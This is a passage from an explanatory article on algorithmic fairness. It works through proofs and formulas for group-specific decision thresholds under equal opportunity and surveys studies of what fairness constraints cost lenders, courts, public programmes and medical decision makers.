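For example, suppose the original rule detains 100 people with a risk of 20% and releases 100 people with a risk of 60%. Swapping the two groups would free 80 harmless people and detain 40 other harmless people. To keep the number of harmless detainees constant, the court detains all 100 high-risk people but releases only 50 of the low-risk people, 40 of whom are harmless. Detaining the high-risk people prevents 60 violent crimes, and releasing the 50 low-risk people allows 10. The court therefore prevents 50 more violent crimes and holds 50 more people, so utility rises by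 50(1 − c).

The exchange takes place within one group and doesn't change its FPR, so the differences in FPR between groups stay the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that, for the same reason, thresholds remain optimal if the law allows the FPRs to differ by up to some fixed amount.

### From detention to lending

A theorem about equal false positive rates for detention may seem to have little to do with equal opportunity. But the decision to release someone is the same decision with the labels reversed. Let D′ = 1 − D be 1 if the court releases the defendant, and let Y′ = 1 − Y be 1 if the defendant would not commit a violent crime. Then

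Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0) = Pr(D′ = 0 | Y′ = 1) = 1 − Pr(D′ = 1 | Y′ = 1).

The FPR of detention is one minus the TPR of release, so equalizing one across groups equalizes the other. The same substitution in the utility gives

E[D(Y − c)] = E[1 − Y′ − c] + E[D′(Y′ − (1 − c))].

The first term does not depend on the decisions. The second is the immediate utility of release, with a cost of 1 − c instead of c. If detaining someone is as bad as 0.3 violent crimes, an unconstrained court detains people whose risk is at least 30%, which means it releases those whose chance of not committing a violent crime is above 70%. Detaining people above a threshold on p is thus the same as releasing people above a threshold on p′ = 1 − p. The theorem therefore also proves that group thresholds maximise immediate utility under equal opportunity for release and any other positive decision, such as granting a loan.

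Suppose a lender approves 100 applicants with p = 0.4 and refuses 50 from the same group with p = 0.8. Of the 100 it approves, it expects 40 to repay and 60 to default. If it approves the other 50 instead, it still expects 40 to repay, but only 10 to default. The TPR is unchanged and the lender expects 50 fewer defaults, which is worth 50c. It can keep making such exchanges until everyone it approves in the group has a higher p than everyone it refuses.

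Other criteria can rule out this exchange. It lowers the group's FPR, which must equal the other group's under equalized odds, and raises its PPV, which must equal the other group's under PPV parity.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that the optimal rule is unique, apart from differences that affect nobody in practice. For lending, the utility of the best rule at each common TPR is strictly concave in that TPR, so it has a single peak. They also show that the result does not require the freedom to choose how many people to detain, because for every value of c there is a detention rate at which the same rule prevents the most violent crime. A lender who can fund only a fixed number of loans can therefore use group thresholds as well, and only their level changes.

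### Did Hardt and colleagues prove that thresholds are optimal?

According to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, nobody had previously established that threshold rules are optimal under these constraints. They write that Hardt and his co-authors "hint at the optimality" of their algorithm, which is in fact optimal, but give no proof.

This is partly accurate but somewhat ungenerous. The short version of the 2016 paper, published in the conference proceedings, states the proposition about the score and the group without proof, but it refers readers to a longer manuscript. The proof there covers every oblivious criterion, including equalized odds, which Theorem 3.2 does not cover. The longer version also states outright, rather than just hinting, that the solution for equal opportunity consists of two deterministic thresholds when the ROC curves are continuous.

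Hardt and colleagues describe the achievable combinations of FPR and TPR as the area under the ROC curve, but they do not show that a rule other than a threshold or a mixture of thresholds can never get above the curve. With an arbitrary score, such a rule can. If everyone with a middling score repays and everyone else defaults, a lender that approves only the middle scores makes no mistakes, while any threshold on that score misclassifies some applicants.

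For the true p, a threshold produces the fewest loans to defaulters at any given TPR. Hardt and colleagues cite the textbook result that, without a fairness constraint, a threshold on p minimises any loss of this kind. Each ratio of error costs corresponds to a family of straight lines in the ROC plane, and in each case a threshold reaches the best line. Because the achievable points form a convex region, its upper-left edge must be the ROC curve of p. The longer paper contained the ingredients of a proof, but Corbett-Davies and his co-authors wrote out the full argument.

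The proof has some practical value, because a rule can use a separate threshold for each group and still be a poor one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention an earlier method, "local massaging", which adjusts decisions until detention rates match among people with similar records. It produces several thresholds, but not the optimal ones, even when it starts from the best single threshold.

### A formula for the cutoffs

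Neither proof gives the cutoffs, but they can be found by putting a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint. If group 1 would have the higher TPR under a common cutoff, the lender has to approve fewer repayers in group 1 and more in group 2 than it would under that cutoff.

Let m₁ be the share of all applicants who belong to group 1 and would repay. It equals the group's share of applicants times its base rate, the share of the group who would repay. Define m₂ in the same way. An approval of someone with success probability p contributes p/m₁ to the TPR of group 1, because only repayers count towards the TPR. If λ is the price per unit of TPR, an approval is worth

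p − c − λp/m₁ in group 1, and p − c + λp/m₂ in group 2.

The lender should approve everyone for whom this is positive, which gives the cutoffs

t₁ = c/(1 − λ/m₁) and t₂ = c/(1 + λ/m₂).

The multiplier λ takes the value that makes the two groups' TPRs equal. The resulting cutoffs maximise the total adjusted value over all possible rules. For any rule with equal TPRs, the amounts subtracted in group 1 and added in group 2 cancel out, so the adjusted total equals the immediate utility. No rule with equal TPRs can therefore have higher immediate utility than these cutoffs. This proof that thresholds are optimal is shorter than the exchange argument. Chzhen and colleagues use the same idea, known as weak duality, to derive their formula, which is the case c = 1/2 with λ = θ/2.

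In the two-group example, m₁ = 1/4 and m₂ = 1/6. With c = 0.5 and λ ≈ 0.0404, the cutoffs are

t₁ = 0.5/(1 − 4 × 0.0404) ≈ 0.596 and t₂ = 0.5/(1 + 6 × 0.0404) ≈ 0.402,

the same values that the ternary search finds.

The price is also the rate at which the lender's utility per applicant would rise as group 1's TPR was allowed to exceed group 2's. With 1,000 applicants in each group, allowing a difference of one percentage point would add about 0.8 units of utility. Each further point would add less, and points beyond 25 would add nothing, because 25 points is the difference under a common cutoff.

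Rearranging the formula shows how the two cutoffs are tied together:

m₁/t₁ + m₂/t₂ = (m₁ + m₂)/c.

The value c is the harmonic mean of the cutoffs, weighted by the number of repayers in each group. Unless the cutoffs are equal, one must be above c and the other below it, as in the two-group example.

Because of the weights, the smaller group's cutoff also usually moves further. If group 2 made up a tenth of the applicants instead of half, the cutoffs would be 0.518 and 0.340. The common TPR would rise from 64.4% to 73.2%, because the lender loses less utility by approving many more people in a small group than by turning away good customers in a large one. The number of people in group 1 who lose a loan they would otherwise have received therefore depends on how many people from group 2 apply.

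Menon and Williamson reached a formula of the same form without requiring exact equality. In their version, the lender minimises its loss minus λ times a measure of fairness. This measure is the error someone would make in guessing an applicant's group from the decision, among people who would repay. The lender chooses λ according to how much accuracy it is willing to give up, and can change it later without retraining the model. Menon and Williamson observe that the correction multiplies p under equal opportunity, but adds a constant to the cutoff under demographic parity. This is because every approval counts equally towards the approval rate, but counts towards the TPR only in proportion to p.

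Later work covers the remaining cases. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives optimal rules for any c when a limited difference between groups is acceptable, first for demographic parity and then for other criteria, including equality of opportunity. Its main tool generalises the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test at a given error rate. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) dates the explicit solution for exact equality of opportunity to 2021, but Chzhen and colleagues published one in 2019.

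Changing the cutoff is also equivalent to changing the costs of errors. A lender with a cutoff of 0.596 behaves like an unconstrained lender for whom a bad loan costs about 1.5 times as much as a missed good one. With a cutoff of 0.402, the ratio is about 0.7. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) applies this equivalence to training, and proves that training a model with suitably adjusted costs for each person yields an optimal fair classifier without adjusting thresholds afterwards.

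### What the proofs assume

Both proofs assume that the lender knows p, but in practice it has only an estimate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had to train their own risk model for real defendants. The available scores came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use. These scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the developers had not fitted them to the defendants' county.

For the optimal rule to be a threshold on a score, the score only has to rank the members of each group in the same order as p, because every threshold on p then corresponds to a threshold on the score. A FICO score works even though it is not a probability. If the score ranks people within a group differently from p, thresholds on it may no longer be optimal, though Hardt and colleagues prove a bound on the loss when the score is close to p in a suitable sense.

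Which rule is optimal also depends on what the lender observes. Someone with a p of 0.6 based on a credit file might have a p of 0.9 if the lender also knew about a new job. The proofs compare rules that use the same information and do not address whether the lender should collect more.

The second assumption is that p has a continuous distribution. Corbett-Davies and colleagues require a positive density everywhere from 0 to 1. This guarantees that some cutoff produces exactly the desired rate, and that only one rule is optimal. Chzhen and colleagues require only that no single value of p is shared by a positive fraction of a group, and that each group includes some people with p of at least 1/2.

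Corbett-Davies and his co-authors consider their condition weak because slightly smoothing any distribution satisfies it. That is reasonable mathematically, but for people at the cutoff, the smoothing amounts to a lottery like the one in Fairlearn's hospital example.

The lender must also know each applicant's group at decision time, because the cutoff depends on it. Menon and Williamson also solve the problem without this assumption. The cutoff then varies with the applicant's features, according to how likely a person who has those features and would repay is to belong to each group.

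Finally, c has to be the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say they could relax this assumption without much effect on their formal results, but they keep it because individual costs and benefits are hard to estimate.

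## What does equal opportunity cost the decision maker?

A fairness constraint cannot raise a decision maker's maximum utility and usually lowers it. In the two-group example, equal opportunity lowers the lender's utility by 6%, but that population is invented. Several studies have estimated the loss from real records.

### American credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. The data cover four racial groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

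Without a bank's accounts to work from, Hardt and colleagues inferred c from a common rule of thumb. Lenders often require a score of 620 for a loan at the prime rate, and 82% of people with that score do not default. They assume that the lender breaks even at this non-default rate. The first column of figures below gives the share of the maximum profit that the lender keeps under each rule. The other two columns apply the same rules to the two-group example, for two values of c.

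| Rule | Credit scores, c = 0.82 | Two-group example, c = 0.5 | Two-group example, c = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 94.0% | 69.1% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 91.0% | 58.0% |

In the credit score example, using a single cutoff for everyone loses 0.7% of the maximum profit because the same score goes with somewhat different repayment rates in different groups. Under this cutoff, black people who would repay a loan are also much less likely to get one than white or Asian people who would repay. Demographic parity reverses this gap and loses more than four times as much profit as equal opportunity.

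Equalized odds costs the lender almost three times as much as equal opportunity because the credit score predicts default better for white people than for the other groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use this extra accuracy to turn away more white defaulters. The lender can't do this under equalized odds, because white defaulters would then have a lower chance of a loan than other defaulters. It has to classify every group as poorly as the group for which the score is least accurate. It also lends more cautiously, so people in all four groups who would repay are slightly less likely to get a loan.

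These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts for any bank. At a score of 620, about 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% default on a given new loan, the outcome a lender cares about. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome because the difference between the two criteria is clearer when the default rate is higher.

### Why the ranking changes

Equalized odds can never give the decision maker more utility than equal opportunity, because every rule that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity. How demographic parity compares with these two depends on the case. In the two-group example with c = 0.5, the best rule under demographic parity uses cutoffs of 0.618 and 0.382, approves 38.2% of each group and keeps 91.0% of the utility, more than equalized odds does.

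Demographic parity substantially reduces the decision maker's utility when the groups have very different shares of people above the break-even point, while equalized odds does so when the score is much more informative in one group than in another. If the groups' ROC curves were identical, a common TPR would imply a common FPR, so equalized odds and equal opportunity would give the decision maker the same utility.

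Demographic parity can cost the lender less than equal opportunity. Suppose half of each group has p = 0.8, and the rest have p = 0.1 in the first group and p = 0.4 in the second. With c = 0.5, the lender approves half of each group, so demographic parity costs nothing. But the TPRs are 89% in the first group and 67% in the second, and equalizing them would cost the lender money.

The last column of the table uses the same population as the column before it, but with a different c, equal opportunity reduces utility by 31% instead of 6%. At a common cutoff of 0.82, the TPR is 33% in group 1 and 9% in group 2, so to close the gap the lender has to refuse many of its best customers or approve many people well below the break-even point. The cutoffs that equalize the TPRs with the least loss of utility are 0.901 for group 1 and 0.723 for group 2, and the lender then makes a small loss on group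 2 as a whole.

### When the number of places is fixed

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss from requiring fairness in terms of crimes instead of money. They used records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and trained a model to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Every rule they compared detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. They repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data, choosing the cutoffs on 70% of the defendants and measuring the results on the rest.

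The rule that prevents the most violent crime uses a single cutoff. It detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who would not commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black and 14% of white defendants. The table shows what happens when the court has to close one of these gaps.

| Constraint | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the single cutoff would release |
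|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Equal FPRs for detention | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

Equal FPRs for detention are the same as equal TPRs for release, so the middle row shows what the court gives up under equal opportunity. If the court applied this rule to all 3,377 defendants, it would detain about 1,013 people. About 140 of them would be people the single cutoff releases, detained in place of the same number of riskier defendants. The estimate treats an arrest as evidence of a crime and no arrest as evidence of no crime.

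Equal opportunity does not always reduce the decision maker's utility this much when the number of places is fixed. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied four programmes that can help only some of the people who need help. In each one, Y = 1 means the person or project has the relevant need, and D = 1 means the programme selects them.

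| Programme | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| Safety inspections of rental housing in San Jose, California | Limited by staffing | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador | 10,000 | Students who are old for their grade and others |
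| Help for school projects at risk of going unfunded on the website DonorsChoose | 1,000 | Schools with more and less poverty |

Without adjustment, the true positive rates (TPRs) were far apart. In the Kansas programme, for example, the model's TPR was 50% higher for white people. Rodolfa and colleagues chose group cutoffs that equalized the TPRs in one period and tested those cutoffs in a later one. The gaps shrank greatly, while the PPV (the share of selected cases with a real need) never changed by more than one percentage point.

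*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) offers the explanation that when far more people need help than the programme can reach, the places can be filled in many ways with people at equally high risk. Replacing someone just above the cutoff in one group with someone just below it in another then barely reduces the decision maker's utility. The total loss is the number of such swaps times the average difference in p between the people removed and those who replace them. In Broward County, this loss was substantial.

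The two results are also closer than "negligible" and "7%" make them sound, because they use different units. In the Kansas programme, 12% of people were later booked into jail, and the model did more than four times as well as random selection, so roughly half of its 500 selections were correct. If that share fell by one percentage point, the model would make five fewer correct selections, a drop of about 2%.

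### Lenders' profits in later studies

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, measured profit on seven loan datasets, each with 1,000 to 307,511 applicants. The two groups are applicants under 25 and older ones. A default costs the lender about as much as a repaid loan earns, whereas Hardt and colleagues assumed that it costs about 4.6 times as much.

They compared eight ways of making a model fairer, including the equalized-odds method of Hardt and colleagues, and measured unfairness as the average of the gaps in TPR and FPR. Using the best results from all the methods, they found that lenders could bring this average below 20 percentage points by giving up 4.9% of their profit. Removing the gap completely cost more than 35%. The 20-point target is lenient. In the two-group example with c = 0.5, the common cutoff would already meet it, with gaps of 25 and 12.5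 points that average 18.75.

The equalized-odds method itself reduced profit by 60% on average and *increased* the error gap by 11%. The effect on profit varied widely between datasets. On data from Taiwan, a profit of 6.4 cents per euro lent became a loss of 0.8 cents, while on British data profit rose slightly.

These figures probably reflect problems with estimation and implementation more than with the criterion. The method should close the gap in the sample used to fit it, so a wider gap among new applicants suggests a problem with the fitting or with how the result was applied. One likely cause is a lack of data. In one dataset, where the error gap doubled, only 2% of applicants were under 25, and each sample used for fitting would have contained about 360 of them. If they defaulted at the overall rate of 7%, the software had to estimate their FPR from about 25 people.

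The benchmark is also imperfect. On the Taiwanese data, five of the eight fairness methods earned more than the model that was supposed to maximise profit. Adding a constraint cannot raise the maximum profit, so some of the measured differences reflect how well each model happened to fit.

Partial fairness also appears to cost little in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), which uses a different criterion, parity in effort. Its method cuts the disparity in effort by more than 80% with only a modest fall in profit.

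Bansal (2025), in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, compared equal opportunity with demographic parity on simulated applicants and concluded that equal opportunity typically costs less. This was true between racial groups, where the lender lost $365,000 under equal opportunity and $450,000 under demographic parity. It was not true between men and women, where the lender lost $404,000 under equal opportunity and $398,000 under demographic parity. But the lender also lost $180,000 with no fairness constraint. It could have satisfied both criteria and lost nothing by refusing everyone, so the simulation does not measure the cost to a lender that sets its cutoffs to maximise profit.

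### Net benefit in medicine

Doctors often judge a prediction model by its net benefit, the good it does minus the harm, measured on a single scale. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured net benefit for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. Y = 1 means the patient would have a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease within ten years, and D = 1 means the patient gets the drug.

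They assume that statins reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, 27.5%, and that the harm of taking them is the same for everyone. Their formula for net benefit then simplifies to

0.275 · E[D(Y − c)],

which is the immediate utility times a constant. Here c is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Pfohl and colleagues take it from clinical guidelines, which use thresholds of 7.5% and 20%.

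They then trained models with a penalty for violating equalized odds, instead of adjusting the thresholds afterwards. A weak penalty did little harm and sometimes helped because it happened to improve calibration. A strong penalty reduced the net benefit for every racial and ethnic group, mostly because the predicted risks were no longer accurate, so doctors who followed the guidelines would treat patients at the wrong level of risk. Correcting the thresholds recovered most of the benefit but also brought back the differences in error rates.

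In lending, the constraint costs the company money and benefits some applicants. In this study, the decision maker's utility is meant to be the patients' benefit, so losing utility harms patients. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend accurate, calibrated predictions for each group and a threshold that reflects how treatment affects patients, even if TPRs and FPRs differ across groups.

They assume that everyone who would benefit can be treated. A clinic with too few places has to set its threshold above the ideal one. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) considers this case. A single higher threshold gives the greatest total benefit, but a lower threshold for the group that benefits least would help that group and reduce the total.

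### Does the cost lead to better predictions?

Hardt and colleagues see the cost as an advantage, because the lender can reduce it by collecting better data. A lender that simply maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group, and the group's creditworthy members then go without loans. Under equal opportunity, assessing the group poorly reduces the lender's own profit.

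We can check the argument using the two-group example with c = 0.5. Suppose the lender can buy better data on group 2. The table shows how much the lender's utility would rise per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| Improvement in group 2's score | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ROC curve as group 1 | 13.9 | 17.0 | 29.4 |
| Perfect prediction | 125.0 | 103.8 | 29.4 |

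The argument holds for the smaller improvement. Equal opportunity raises the value of the data by about a fifth, and equalized odds more than doubles it, because a better score for group 2 also lets the lender use more of what it knows about group 1. For perfect prediction, the order is reversed, and under equalized odds the lender gains nothing from predicting group 2 better than group 1. The criteria give a lender more reason to improve its predictions for the worse-predicted group until they match those for the other group, but can give it less reason to improve them further.

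Hardt and colleagues add that equalized odds gives a stronger incentive than equal opportunity when a group is small, because the utility loss it causes does not shrink in proportion to the group's size. In the example, if group 2 falls from half of the applicants to a tenth, the loss from equal opportunity drops from 6.0% to 1.5% of utility, but the loss from equalized odds drops only from 13.5% to 12.0%.

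It is unclear whether companies would respond in this way. The studies of credit, detention, public programmes and statins all use existing data, and none observes a company deciding how much to spend on prediction. The debate therefore rests on economic models, one of which leads to the opposite conclusion.

*“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Fu, Aseri and colleagues) models a company that chooses how much to invest in an algorithm. The algorithm separates good applicants from bad ones better in the regular group than in the protected group. Under equal opportunity, the company invests less, has a less accurate algorithm and earns less profit than under a rule that requires the same cutoff for everyone. If bad applicants are costly enough, both groups are also worse off.

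The proofs in *“Un”Fair ML Algorithms* show how this happens. Let a and b measure how well the algorithm separates applicants in the regular and the protected group. Both are proportional to the company's investment, and a is larger. In a risky market with a common cutoff, the company approves a share b/(1 − a) of the good applicants in the regular group and b/(1 − b) in the protected group. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, these shares are 50% and 43%. Under equal opportunity, the company lowers the regular group's share to 43%. The algorithm then earns the company less, so the company invests less in it. If it cuts investment by a tenth, b falls to 0.27 and the share of good applicants approved falls to 37% in both groups.

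This result depends on the assumption that a single investment improves predictions for both groups in fixed proportions. The company therefore cannot respond as Hardt and colleagues have in mind, by spending money specifically on the group it predicts worst. Fu and colleagues test other objections and find that their conclusion about investment still holds when accuracy improves with the number of past approvals, and when equal opportunity encourages more people in the protected group to become good applicants.

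*The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2023) examines applicants' incentives. It builds on a model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury in which an employer's low expectations of a group can discourage its members from acquiring skills, since they expect to be doubted anyway. Their lack of skills then confirms the employer's expectations. Affirmative action does not necessarily break this cycle, but Zhu proves that requiring equal TPRs does, provided that the employer's beliefs come from a machine-learning model, so that a regulator can write rules about them.

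## Does the solution hold for other decision-maker utilities?

So far the lender has only maximised immediate utility, with a single cost c for everyone. A real decision maker may also lose goodwill by turning away good customers, run out of money to lend, lend more to some people than to others, or care about the mix of people it selects. With equal opportunity as the constraint, group cutoffs on p are still the solution under some of these changes but not others. In most cases, this depends on the ratio of the expected gain from approving an applicant to the applicant's p.

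### Any table of payoffs

The lender can attach a payoff to each of the four combinations of decision and outcome. Baumann and colleagues reduce these payoffs to two numbers: α, the lender's gain from approving rather than refusing someone who would repay, and β, the same gain for someone who would default, which is usually negative. Approving an applicant changes the expected payoff by αp + β(1 − p), which is linear in p. Since α is the earlier cost of refusing a repayer and −β is the cost of approving a defaulter, the payoffs again affect the choice of rule only through c = −β/(α − β). The two banks below look different but should always make the same decisions.

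| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Loan repaid | 7 | 5 |
| Loan not repaid | −3 | −2 |
| Refuses someone who would repay | 0 | −2 |
| Refuses someone who would default | 0 | 1 |

The first is the simulated bank of Baumann and colleagues. The second earns less on good loans, but it also counts turning away a good customer as a loss and turning away a bad one as a gain. In both cases α = 7, β = −3 and c = 0.3.

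Group cutoffs therefore remain optimal for these banks, and only their values change. In the two-group example, the cutoffs must give both groups the same TPR and satisfy 3/t₁ + 2/t₂ = 5/c, where 5/c is now 16.7 instead of 10.

| c = 0.3 | Common cutoff | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, groups 1 and 2 | 0.300, 0.300 | 0.371, 0.233 |
| TPR, groups 1 and 2 | 91.0%, 78.4% | 86.2%, 86.2% |
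| FPR, groups 1 and 2 | 49.0%, 34.3% | 39.6%, 45.1% |
| Approval rate, groups 1 and 2 | 70.0%, 49.0% | 62.9%, 58.8% |
| Immediate utility per 1,000 applicants in each group | 245.0 + 114.3 | 242.5 + 111.0 |
| Share of unconstrained utility | 100% | 98.4% |

Equal opportunity reduces this lender's utility by 1.6%, compared with 6.0% at c = 0.5 and 31% at c = 0.82. A lender that can tolerate more defaults already approves most of the people who would repay in both groups, so the gap between the groups is smaller.

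### A fixed number of places

A court has a limited number of cells, and a lender has limited capital. If the lender must make exactly K loans, their total cost is cK whichever applicants it picks. Maximising E[D(Y − c)] is then the same as maximising E[DY], the expected number of good loans, which does not depend on c.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues show in Proposition 3.3 that group cutoffs remain optimal under such a limit. In the proof, they also show that every limit corresponds to some c, because the optimal detention rate rises continuously from 0% to 100% as c falls from 1 to 0.

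With two groups, the limit makes the calculation easier because two conditions, equal TPRs and the right total number of approvals, determine the two cutoffs. Suppose the lender in the two-group example can approve only a fifth of all applicants. The cutoffs are then 0.781 and 0.574, and the TPR is 39.0% in both groups. A lender with unlimited funds and c = 0.683 would choose the same cutoffs. If the limit were raised slightly, the additional borrowers would come from both groups and have an average p of 0.683.

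Without the fairness constraint, the lender would make the same number of loans by approving everyone above 0.694, with TPRs of 51.9% and 22.4%. If 400 of 2,000 applicants received loans, the lender would expect 334 to be repaid, compared with 325 under equal opportunity.

A limit has no effect if it is above the share of applicants the lender wants to approve. The lender with c = 0.3 wants to approve 60.9% of applicants under equal opportunity. If it has funds for 70%, it leaves some funds unused, and c matters again.

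### Gains that do not follow a straight line

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), which studies how lending rules change the credit scores of the groups they apply to, allows a more general payoff. The institution gains u(x) from approving someone with score x, and u need not be linear in p. The paper's examples include an advertiser that wants clicks, and a college that gains donations when a student succeeds and loses scholarship money when one fails.

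To see which rule is best, fix the TPR of one group. The group contains a given number of people who would repay, so a fixed TPR means a fixed expected number of repayers among those approved. Each approval adds p to that number and u to the lender's utility. The lender is in the position of someone filling a container of fixed size with goods that can be divided, who should start with the goods worth most per litre. It should rank applicants by

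u(x)/p(x),

the gain per expected repayer, and approve from the top until it reaches the required TPR. A cutoff on the score does this if the ratio rises with the score. For immediate utility the ratio is (p − c)/p = 1 − c/p, which rises with p.

A threshold rule can fail to be optimal even when the lender's expected gain from an applicant rises with the repayment probability p. Suppose the lender expects to gain 0.09 from an applicant with p = 0.9 and 0.08 from one with p = 0.5. The gain per expected repayer is 0.10 for the first and 0.16 for the second. If the lender has to give up nine expected repayers to lower the group's TPR, it can refuse ten of the safer applicants and lose 0.90, or refuse 18 of the riskier ones and lose 1.44. It does better by refusing the safer applicants, although it expects to gain more from each of them.

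Liu and colleagues state two conditions for a cutoff to be optimal under equal opportunity: u must rise with the score, and so must u/p. The second condition is enough on its own. Where u is positive and p rises with the score, a rising u/p already implies a rising u. The first condition adds a restriction only where the lender expects a loss, and a cutoff can be optimal there without it. Suppose the lender loses 0.10 on each applicant with p = 0.2 and 0.12 on each with p = 0.4. To gain four expected repayers, it can approve 20 applicants with p = 0.2 and lose 2.0, or ten with p = 0.4 and lose 1.2. It should therefore approve applicants with the higher p first, even though it loses more on each of them.

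Their Theorem 6.2 also locates the cutoffs. If the score is p and has a continuous distribution, the condition becomes

m₁ · u(t₁)/t₁ + m₂ · u(t₂)/t₂ = 0,

where m₁ and m₂ are again the shares of all applicants who belong to each group and would repay. With u = p − c, this is the earlier rule that c is the weighted harmonic mean of the two cutoffs.

For a table of payoffs, the ratio is α − β + β/p, which rises with p only if β is negative. A cutoff that approves applicants with the highest p first is therefore right as long as the lender loses money on defaulters. If collateral covers every default with some profit left over, and repaid loans are profitable too, the lender approves everyone and the TPR is 100% in both groups. But a lender that earns its money from penalty fees might profit from defaulters and lose money on punctual customers. It would then meet any required TPR by approving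 applicants with the lowest p first.

Ordinary interest rates can also break the condition. For example, a lender might set each applicant's rate to earn an average of 2 cents per dollar lent, with a maximum rate of 36% and the whole loan lost if the borrower defaults. Someone with p = 0.98 would pay about 4%, and someone with p = 0.75 would pay the maximum. Below 0.75 the lender would earn less than 2 cents, and below 0.735 it would lose money. The ratio u/p rises to 0.027 at p = 0.75 and then falls to 0.020 as p approaches 1.

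If this lender has to reduce a group's TPR, it first refuses the people just above 0.735. Once it has refused everyone below about 0.746, it also starts refusing the safest applicants. Each of them brings in the same 2 cents as a riskier applicant but contributes more to the TPR, so refusing them gives up less profit for the same reduction. The best rule then approves people between a lower and an upper cutoff. The lender reaches this point only if it needs a large enough reduction. The example assumes that the interest rate does not affect anyone's chance of repaying.

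### Payoffs that differ between people

In all these cases, two applicants with the same p were worth the same to the lender, but they may not be when loans differ in size. For example, suppose c = 0.5 and two applicants with p = 0.9 each want a loan of 0.225 units, while three applicants from the same group with p = 0.6 each want a loan of 1.2 units. The lender expects to gain 0.09 on each of the first two and 0.12 on each of the other three.

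| | Two applicants, p = 0.9 | Three applicants, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected repayers | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total expected gain | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Gain per expected repayer | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Refusing the three applicants with p = 0.6 lowers the group's TPR by the same amount as refusing the other two, but costs the lender twice as much. A lender using a threshold on p refuses the three.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues' remark that individual costs would not much affect their formal results is only partly right. The best rule still sets a threshold within each group, but the threshold applies to the gain per expected repayer instead of p. Knowing the group and p is no longer enough for the lender, because the size of the loan matters too.

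The Lagrange multiplier λ shows how size enters. A loan of size s to a member of group 1 is worth s(p − c) − λp/m₁, and one to a member of group 2 is worth s(p − c) + λp/m₂. The cutoffs on p are therefore

t₁ = c/(1 − λ/(s·m₁)) and t₂ = c/(1 + λ/(s·m₂)).

Both cutoffs are close to c for large loans and far from it for small ones. Suppose that, regardless of p, half of each group in the two-group example wants a loan of 0.5 units and the other half wants a loan of 1.5 units. With c = 0.5, the best rule under equal opportunity is as follows.

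| | Small loans | Large loans | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, group 1 | 0.657 | 0.543 | |
| Cutoff, group 2 | 0.368 | 0.447 | |
| TPR, group 1 | 56.8% | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| TPR, group 2 | 69.3% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

The lender keeps 95.5% of its unconstrained utility, compared with 94.0% if it ignores loan size and uses the cutoffs 0.596 and 0.402. It keeps more because it closes the TPR gap mostly on small loans. Overall the TPRs are equal, but among people who would repay a large loan, 70.5% of group 1 and 58.0% of group 2 get one. Under equal opportunity, a small loan counts as much as a large one. A regulator who cares about the amount of credit would have to require equal TPRs for each size of loan, or weight the TPR by the sum lent.

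*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) studies a problem in which both benefits and costs vary between people. A public defender's office wants to offer clients free rides to court, since someone who misses a hearing may go to jail. Under the simplest policy, the office estimates how much a ride would raise each client's chance of appearing, divides this by the price of the ride, and offers rides first to the clients with the highest ratios. The scarce resource in the denominator is money here and expected repayers under equal opportunity.

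They applied this ranking to records from Santa Clara County, California, assuming that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who gets a ride appears in court. With a budget of about $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the courthouse. If the office also had to equalize TPRs, it could not rank clients by a single ratio fixed in advance. It would have to subtract two amounts from each client's benefit, one for the price of the ride and one for the client's effect on the TPR, and offer a ride to each client whose result was positive.

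### Caring about the mix of people selected

A college may value a diverse class in itself, or because students learn from one another. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give diversity in education as a case where a single threshold for everyone may not be best, since admitting one student affects the others. They also give the example of lending, where different standards for different groups might improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

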